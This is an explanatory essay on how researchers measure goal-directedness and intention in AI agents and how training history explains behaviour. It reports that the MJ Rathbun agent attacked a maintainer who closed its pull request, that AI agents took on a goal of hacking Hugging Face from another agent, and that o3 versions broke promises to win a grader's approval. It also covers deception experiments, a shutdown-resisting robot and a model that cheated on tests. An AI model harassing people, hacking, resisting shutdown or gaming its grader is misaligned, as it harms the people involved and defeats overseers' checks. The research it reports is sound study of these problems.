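MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a given goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

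1. Choose a goal to test. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. ("Maximum entropy" means "as random as possible".) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence. In this case, each such policy simply goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
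3. Pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse, which is the one with a probability of 0.8.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves. It is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the same figure for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score on a bigger problem doesn't by itself mean that the mouse pursues the goal more consistently.

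If nobody knows what the goal might be, a computer can search a large set of possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the official goal fell, because an agent is more likely to end up in a larger area by accident. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered.

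Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward at random and then finds a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. In small decision problems with ten states and four actions, the best clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, which policies made for a reward did less. The measure indicates whether a policy looks as if it serves some goal, but doesn't identify the goal.

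MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score depends on which effects the researcher decides to measure. Any machine that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For the MJ Rathbun agent, the researcher would have to choose an effect in the world, such as whether a maintainer merges the change. The GitHub logs alone wouldn't be enough to calculate the score, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve.

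### Close to the worst it could have done

After an accident, people usually want to know about one event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, ask how close a machine's policy came to the policy that would have made the event as likely as possible. For a car that has hit a pedestrian, a computer works out the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision that any reasonable way of driving could have produced. The intention quotient is the position of the car's actual policy between them:

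intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The scope of agency is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, and it shows how much the car's choices mattered. Suppose the most dangerous driving would have led to a collision with probability 0.9, the safest with 0.1, and the car's own policy with 0.7. The scope is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

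Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a collision on a slippery road, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian from the car. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to call behaviour intentional. Averaged over the moments before the crash, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was 0.18, so they had too little evidence. They then ran the same policy in similar scenarios, changing how slippery the road was, whether the truck was there and how cautious the pedestrian was. With 21 scenarios, the scope reached 0.5 and the quotient was about 0.84, so they concluded that there was evidence of intentional behaviour. When they compared this car with two others, the final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. They still could not reach a conclusion about the car with a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios.

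Even a quotient of 0.86 doesn't show that the car was trying to hit anyone. If driving fast makes both an early arrival and a collision more likely, a car whose only goal is to arrive early will also have a high quotient for collisions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim that their method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it ignores the car's beliefs.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

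*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention that can separate the early arrival from the collision. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. This definition concerns the results for which an agent chose its action, so it is narrower than intention as a commitment to a course of action.

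In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, a speeding car might as well drive slowly if it were guaranteed to arrive early, but a guaranteed collision would give it no reason to slow down.

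Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, look good and pay less tax, and who would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. The test then has to treat several outcomes as guaranteed at once, and it counts as intended only the smallest set that makes another action just as good. This excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter. Means to an end count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on.

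An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. A man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Researchers often don't know what a machine believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. They change the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed and see whether the machine behaves differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the machine acts optimally however the situation is changed, and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real machines meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

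They applied the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end as before, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

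Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

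In one odd result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful, in which case the test may have been right about its intention. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

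A similar test of the MJ Rathbun agent would repeat the closed request many times, sometimes telling the agent that another maintainer had already merged its change. If the attacks mostly stopped in those runs, getting the code merged was probably one of its reasons for attacking. If they continued, exposing unfair treatment would be a better candidate. But this test could mislead in the same way as the C-4 test.

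### Too many agents in one machine

All these methods start with a particular goal or set of goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) instead start with a machine's behaviour and ask which goals and beliefs would fit it, in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They study "as-if" agency, or when we can consistently treat something as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it really is one.

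In this framework, an observer ascribes goals and beliefs to a machine by imagining an environment the machine might take itself to be in and an event that counts as success. The ascription is permissible if the machine's policy gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

They prove that every system has at least one permissible ascription. For example, if no action affects success, every policy is equally good. They also prove that for any machine that behaves deterministically, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only best one, such as an environment where the slightest departure from that behaviour would permanently ruin its chances. So we could always say that the MJ Rathbun agent wanted to publish exactly those 1,100 words, which would fit its behaviour perfectly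 without explaining it.

More plausible ascriptions can also conflict. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. The machine can't tell the rooms apart, and a second success adds nothing. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if its first move failed. An observer who sees it choose B might conclude that it believes it is in room Y, but the same choice fits a machine that thinks it is nine times as likely to be in room X.

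Earlier work on internal states had found the same abundance. McGregor and colleagues report that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor showed in 2021 that a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs under fairly weak conditions, and that such interpretations are not unique when they exist. McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength because observers can choose how to take the intentional stance as well as whether to take it.

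*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, questions whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can tell agents from non-agents. If every system is optimal for some goal, optimal behaviour can't distinguish agents. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well descriptions predict behaviour, and the general version of their method also gives more weight to shorter descriptions. Spelled out, "it wants to do exactly what it did" is as long as a full record of the behaviour, so it would get less weight than "it wants the magenta balloon". McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't yet include a way to judge which ascriptions are better.

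Their challenge has some force if we allow every possible computer program as a device, because one of those programs works out what an agent would do and then does it. The agent description's advantage over the device description is therefore limited by the length of such a program, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit.

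### Missing cheese and finer goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its objections to behavioural measures use the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues.

Suppose there is no cheese on the grid. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random pursues the cheese as well as any other behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score here is zero. If the mouse's moves don't affect whether it gets cheese, the goal predicts only random movement, which is no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it matters little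 if we read the score as MacDermott and colleagues do, as the amount of evidence for a goal.

A different problem is that the measure uses the real grid rather than the one the mouse believes in. A hungry mouse could search the whole grid for cheese that it wrongly believes is there and still score zero. McGregor and colleagues allow for false beliefs, but in doing so they allow too many interpretations.

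Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can distinguish some of these goals by experiment, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different kind. But each answer leaves room for a finer question, and no list of experiments will answer every such question.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems supports this objection. If a mouse's moves affect its final goal only through an intermediate step, the mouse will score at least as high for the intermediate step as for the final goal. The score therefore can't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that wants to stand on the square where the cheese is. A better test would be to give the mouse the cheese and see whether it still walks to the square.

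We don't need a complete description of a goal to explain an action, though. "It wanted cheese" is enough to explain why the mouse went left rather than right. We need a more specific goal only to explain why it chose cheddar rather than brie.

### Two mice

The most important objection for multi-agent systems is that the causal diagrams MacDermott and colleagues use can't contain loops, which arise when each agent's best move depends on the other's. For example, two mice might race for the same cheese while watching each other. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, A may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. B's best move depends on which it is, while A's best move depends on how B would respond. Game theory can handle such loops by looking for a pair of strategies where neither mouse would gain by changing only its own. But the work grows exponentially with the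 number of possible decisions, and the researcher has to assume from the start whether the mice are competing or cooperating.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend a simpler approach that treats every other agent as part of the environment. They argue that it makes no difference to a single car whether a pedestrian follows a clever plan or moves at random, as long as the model has the right probabilities. This could work for two trained machines, A and B, whose policies no longer change. A researcher could hold B's policy fixed while measuring A, then hold A's policy fixed while measuring B.

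The resulting score would describe A only when A faces this B. If B keeps learning, or rewrites its own instructions as OpenClaw agents can, the probabilities soon go out of date. The intention quotient is especially vulnerable because it depends on what would have happened if A had acted quite differently, and B might then have acted differently too. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions, and harms that a group causes without any member intending them, to future work.

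### Simulations instead of scores

Rajcic and Søgaard propose letting several agents act in a realistic simulation to study how goal-directed behaviour arises. Researchers would vary the constraints on the agents and watch, for example, whether they persist in what they are doing, respond to social norms or intervene to change their surroundings. They would not need to assume that an agent represents a goal internally. The proposal draws partly on research on mice whose brains track progress through a task instead of representing a specific goal.

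For the MJ Rathbun case, such a simulation might be a copy of GitHub on which other programs play maintainers who refuse contributions politely, rudely or without giving a reason. Researchers could run it hundreds of times and count the attacks. They could also check whether agents attack more often after reading one another's posts, which they couldn't learn by testing a single agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that it may be hard to know how well a simulation matches real life, and that a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic, because people will keep finding new uses for agents. We also can't say that an agent persisted without saying what it persisted in, which again raises the question of how to describe its goal. Simulations are therefore better used to produce behaviour for testing proposed goals than to replace those goals.

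The broader claim that a score measures only how well a system fits a chosen model seems right, but the score is still useful. A car's speed is also relative to something, usually the road, and everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who uses Orseau and colleagues' devices and agents will get losses of 18.16 and 11.31 for the path to the magenta balloon. We can also use scores to compare models. When the triangle changed direction halfway, the agents that could switch goals predicted its path far better than those that couldn't, which was a good reason to prefer them.

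We can't quote a score without saying which goals, rivals and surroundings it assumes. If reasonable changes to these reverse the result, we don't yet know whether the goal explains the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably accept this, since they say they don't consider the measures "fundamentally misguided" and want researchers to state the assumptions openly.

### Measurements on language models

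Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied some of these ideas to language models in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI had released in 2025. They gave the model a text map on which it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, from open spaces to mazes, and counted how many moves lay on a shortest route.

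The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to some accidental feature of the map. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. Saying that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its moves but not its mistakes. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at random, whereas this model's mistakes were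 mostly moves towards the key, so adding an attraction to keys to the description would predict its behaviour better. It is less clear whether to call that attraction a second goal or a habit.

The mistakes on large mazes are ambiguous too, because a model that fails may not be pursuing the goal or may just be bad at mazes. Arghal and colleagues point to a measure by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that is meant to separate the two. It estimates what a model can do, then how much of that ability the model uses.

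In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader test for regulators, which gives an AI system from 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system that only reacts gets 0 for purpose, and the test checks whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert the system. The total is meant to indicate how much oversight the system needs. It doesn't identify the system's goal, so it can't explain a particular act.

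The same is true of the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes about half the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that on software tasks it had risen to about sixteen hours by May 2026. This shows that AI systems can keep working towards a result for a long time, but not what a goal is or where it came from. The same paper reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent gave it to them. A measure of goal-directedness could have shown that this goal predicted their behaviour very well without showing that it came from another agent.

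*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this problem for experiments in which language models deceive people. A model's response depends on its training, its input and some randomness, and the randomness supplies no goal. If the researchers put the objective in the prompt, the deception may be real but the objective may still be entirely theirs. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception had shown the objective to be the model's own. Removing every trace of the objective from the prompt would rule out one outside source, but the objective could still have come from training.

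## What training history explains

A machine's training history is the sequence of data, outputs, feedback and adjustments that produced its current policy. When a machine pursues a goal that appears nowhere in its prompt, its training is the obvious place to look for the source. Biologists similarly explain the parts of animals by their evolutionary history, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about what such explanations can establish.

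### What a trait did in the past

Male stag beetles have huge jaws, which biologists explain by their use in fighting other males. The relevant fights are those of earlier beetles, since a beetle grows its jaws before it fights. Earlier males with bigger jaws won more fights and left more offspring, which inherited the jaws. A selection explanation like this one explains a trait by the past effects that preserved or strengthened it.

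In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright used this idea to define a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright held that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse objected that it would give a function to a leak in a gas hose that continues because the fumes overcome everybody who comes to fix it, though nobody thinks the leak is for poisoning people.

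Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander therefore defined a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it, a view called the selected-effects theory. A pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. Its function depends on its history rather than on what it can do now. The theory also implies that detonating gas wasn't the function of the light switch that blew up a building, because that effect isn't why builders keep installing switches.

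Machines don't have offspring, so the theory needs some adjustment to apply to them. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that a trait can acquire a function without anything reproducing, as long as it outlasts its rivals because of what it does. They imagine a rat in an unfamiliar place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. Red things activate one connection in its brain, blue things another, and at first either connection makes the rat try to eat. Only the first connection gets the rat food, so it survives and the second disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat.

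Justine Kingsbury objected that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, and hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that rocks don't compete. One rock's erosion doesn't affect how fast another erodes, whereas one connection in a brain can gain because another loses. They add that the rocks are sorted only once, while species and brains can build new adaptations on old ones.

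A trained policy's possible actions compete with one another. In any situation, their probabilities add up to 1, so training can't make one action likelier without making others less likely. Later training also builds on whatever earlier training strengthened.

A selection explanation of the attack on Shambaugh would have to name an earlier effect that training rewarded. Perhaps one of the models was trained on programming tasks where retrying after a failure usually raised the score, and this strengthened a tendency to persist after any kind of refusal. The tendency would then have the function of getting tasks finished, and the attack would be a misfire, like a moth circling a lamp. This is a guess, and outsiders would need the companies' training records to check it.

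### Triggers and wiring

An explanation that mentions only training leaves out what Shambaugh did. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that a full explanation needs. When a bell rings and a dog's mouth waters, the bell is the triggering cause, the event that sets off the behaviour. The structuring cause is whatever made the dog respond to bells in this way, perhaps weeks of hearing one just before meals.

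For the MJ Rathbun agent, the closed pull request was the triggering cause. The structuring causes include the training of the models it ran on, the software that kept feeding them events, and the personality file. Other agents presumably ran on the same models without attacking anyone, so training can't explain why this agent attacked when those didn't. Training might explain why a model given such a personality file and a closed pull request produces an attack rather than a joke.

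Dretske also thought that learning is what turns mere behaviour into action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for an output to count as an action:

1. Internal states of a certain type correlate with some feature of the system's surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

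Suppose a bird tries eating various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Seeing a red pellet puts its visual system into a particular state, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had not indicated red pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to do it. So the fact that the state indicates red pellets is part of the structuring cause of the pecking. Dretske concluded that the bird pecks because it believes there are red pellets in front of it.

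A thermostat meets the first condition, since something inside it varies with the temperature, but it never learned to switch on the heating. Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and flowers would be agents. Butlin finds that answer unsatisfying, but grants Dretske the requirement in order to raise a different objection.

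### Functions from labels, goals from rewards

The objection concerns AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a program showed it pictures, compared its answers with the correct labels, and adjusted its weights (the numerical settings that store what it has learned). Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything, and Butlin says that it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

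AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer for each input and the machine's own answer doesn't affect the next input. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward, which doesn't identify the best action, and each action affects the situation the machine faces next. To do well, the machine has to learn to take some actions only because of what they make possible later.

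Q-learning, a method that DeepMind used for a program that played Atari games, shows how training can achieve this. The machine keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α determines how much of that error to correct.

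Suppose a robot can either pick up a parcel worth 2, which ends the task, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a room with a parcel worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and all the estimates start at zero. If the robot goes through the door three times, its estimates change as follows.

| Pass | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for taking the parcel inside |
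|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first pass, the estimate for opening the door stays at 0, because the robot doesn't yet expect any reward in the room. Taking the parcel then raises the estimate for that action to 5, halfway to 10. On the second pass, opening the door leads to a situation worth 5, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than the nearby parcel can be worth. With more passes, the estimate for the door approaches 9.

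The trained robot opens the door because, in training, opening it led to a later reward. In Butlin's view, to have a goal, a system needs training that is sensitive to how one output changes the next input and that favours outputs for what they contribute over a whole episode. A robot programmed with the route through the door would take the same steps, but it wouldn't count as an agent because it never learned them. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally wouldn't count either, since its choices don't change the situation it faces.

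This history also depends partly on chance. If the robot picks up the nearby parcel once, its estimate for that action rises to 1, while its estimate for opening the door stays at 0. A robot that always chose the action with the highest estimate would never open the door. Designers therefore usually make such machines act at random some of the time.

Bad luck can have lasting effects too. Suppose an action brings a reward of 10 half the time and −6 the other half, for an average of 2. A machine that gets −6 on its first try will lower its estimate to −3, and may then stick to doing nothing, which it values at zero. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) calls this tendency the "hot stove effect", and criticises the usual practice of training a model many times but reporting only its best or average performance. The average can't explain why one machine avoids an action that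 another machine, with the same design and task, takes.

### Purposes in the training data

In 2022 Butlin did not count language models as agents if they had learned only to predict the next word of a text. During that training the model's guess has no effect on the words it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for its effect on what follows. When people later use the model to write paragraphs, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model never learned to exploit this.

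Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a command they issue changes their next input. These models fit Butlin's description of an agent much better.

Butlin considers a harder case, in which engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does and use supervised learning to train a second machine to copy it. The copy would open the door too, but Butlin denies that it has a goal. The later reward explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, because the reward shaped the machine that produced the training data.

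The attack on Shambaugh could have either kind of history. People write angry posts about those who turn them down partly because such posts sometimes work. A model that had only learned to continue human text might write one even if none of its own earlier outputs had been rewarded, and the purpose would have belonged to the people it learned from. Or reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency to pressure people who block a task. Researchers with copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning could give both the same closed request and compare how often they attacked. AI companies already collect evidence of this general kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning, partly to find out how training contributes to it.

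Two stages of training could explain the same tendency. A model might first apologise because the people in its training text did, and keep apologising because the people who scored its answers liked it. Similarly, a penguin's flippers evolved from wings that were for flying, but they no longer have that function. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function.

### Why this machine has the trait

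If a teacher admits only children who can already read, that rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read. It doesn't explain why Sam, one of those children, can read, because Sam learned at home. The philosopher Elliott Sober used an example like this to argue that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why any particular individual has it.

Neander replied that selection also helps to create the traits it later sorts. An eye needs many changes, each of which builds on earlier ones. Once selection has spread an early version through a population, a further improvement is far more likely to arise in an animal that can benefit from it. Garson and Papineau use the same argument to show that selection can help explain how complex traits originate.

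Sober's defenders can accept this and still ask why a particular animal has the eyes it has. The spread of an early eye made it more likely that *some* animal would have a better one. But this particular animal has its eyes because of the genes it got from its parents, and with different parents it arguably would have been a different animal.

This doubt mostly doesn't apply to training. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of a single network in whatever direction improves its score. Training therefore changes how that same network behaves, as if the teacher had let Sam in first and then taught Sam to read.

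If a company trains twenty versions of a model and then releases the most polite, its choice explains why customers get a polite model. To explain why that version is more polite than the other nineteen, we have to look at how its training differed, perhaps only in the random numbers it started with.

Neander's point about origins also applies to machines, because a reward can't directly strengthen something a machine never does. Suppose a task requires two unusual steps in a row, and the machine at first takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. It will complete the sequence about once in 10,000 attempts. If training rewards the first step alone until the machine almost always takes it, the machine will complete the sequence about once in 100 attempts. The earlier rewards then help to explain why the machine came to perform the sequence at all, as well as why it kept performing it.

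"Selection" describes supervised learning less precisely than it describes reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner tries various actions, and training strengthens the ones that score well. In supervised learning, the training program already has the right answer and adjusts the network towards it, so there need not be any competing answers to select from. Butlin still finds the two processes alike in an important way, because both keep combinations of weights that have the right effects and change those that have the wrong ones.

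### A copy without a history

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the weights of a trained language model. The accidental model would have the same output probabilities as the trained one for every input. It would be a machine version of Swampman, a perfect replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. If a machine's history makes no difference to what it does, it is hard to see how that history can explain its behaviour.

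Ordinary copies don't raise this problem. When a company copies a model to another computer, the copy has its weights because of the training, just as the original does. Only a replica that arose independently of the training lacks that history.

The objection is right that anyone who knew a model's weights and input, and could do the calculation, could predict its next output without knowing how it was trained. But the training still helps explain why the model behaves as it does. Similarly, a complete scan of the dog's brain would predict that its mouth will water at the bell, but the weeks of meals explain why its brain is like that. The replica has no such history, so its brain is like that only by chance.

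Training history also has a practical use that a list of weights lacks. If training gave a model a bad habit, developers can change that part of the training before they make the next model. The accidental model came from a random number generator, so they would have no training to change.

The objection is stronger against the claim that only a machine with the right history can be an agent. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, and would have to say the same of the accidental model. Two machines could then behave identically in every situation although only one of them acts for a goal. Butlin replies that what happens at the moment of acting wouldn't alone separate AlexNet from the Atari program, because neither reasons much before it produces an output. Researchers might still find an internal difference between the two, for example if one of them planned ahead.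 We can use a real machine's history to explain its behaviour without settling whether the accidental model is an agent.

### Reward and goal

Butlin's account links having a goal to reward, but Butlin adds that it isn't an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A machine can earn high rewards reliably without aiming at them or representing them in any way. In many common methods, the reward never reaches the policy, because only the program that adjusts the weights uses it. (Q-learning is closer to an exception, since its estimates are predictions of reward.)

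The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a machine keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal its developers had in mind. The agent could learn this behaviour because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin. For the agent that trained with coins in many places, always running right would often have failed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a similar failure in medicine, where a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

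In CoinRun, running right and going for the coin earned equal rewards in training, so the rewards don't explain why the agent learned to run right. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its predictions of what a machine will learn on how far a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that training strengthens, and on how likely the pattern was to begin with. The first factor was equal for both patterns, so the second would have decided which one the agent learned, and running right is presumably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

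Gradient descent changes a machine's weights in small steps, so a policy that would earn a very high reward may never arise if the policies on the way to it earn too little. We therefore can't explain a machine's behaviour just by pointing out that it would have earned a high reward.

A machine could also learn to pursue the reward itself, or the approval of the program that grades its work. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a machine that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

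To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of a version further on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

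The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents cut the early version's promise-breaking to well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this was because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

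Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. A model is less likely to recognise the test if it reads about the grader during training.

Højmark and colleagues have evidence that the late version was not simply better at absorbing documents, which would have made it follow anyone's preferences more closely. They also gave models beliefs about who preferred which style of code, such as double or single quotation marks, and measured whose preference the models followed across 14 sets of programming tasks. As training went on, models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of other authorities. When neither authority was a grader, the effect changed comparatively little.

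These results come from a single training run, so researchers can't tell from them which part of the training was responsible. They need to compare models whose training histories differ in a known way. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher reward. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

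A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, makes the related argument that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of other goals plausible.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

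Reward-seeking might become more common because working out what the grader will reward is useful on almost every task. Suppose a machine goes through 1,000 training episodes of the same task. A trick that works only on that task could be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the episodes are instead split equally among 100 tasks, each task's trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but reward-seeking can still be reinforced in every episode. Reward-seeking could therefore become stronger than the tricks even if the machine rarely used it at first, provided that practising it on one task makes the machine more likely to use it on the next.

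*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning (RL). In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate at the end. Within the range the paper examines, though, enough variety can always make up for a rare start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments like the one about variety, which have mostly been qualitative.

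If varied training does favour reward-seeking, a model may become reward-seeking without any particular reward having been set badly. Even if every task had a sensible grader, the variety of tasks could still favour paying attention to graders, a result developers would not have intended when they chose the tasks.

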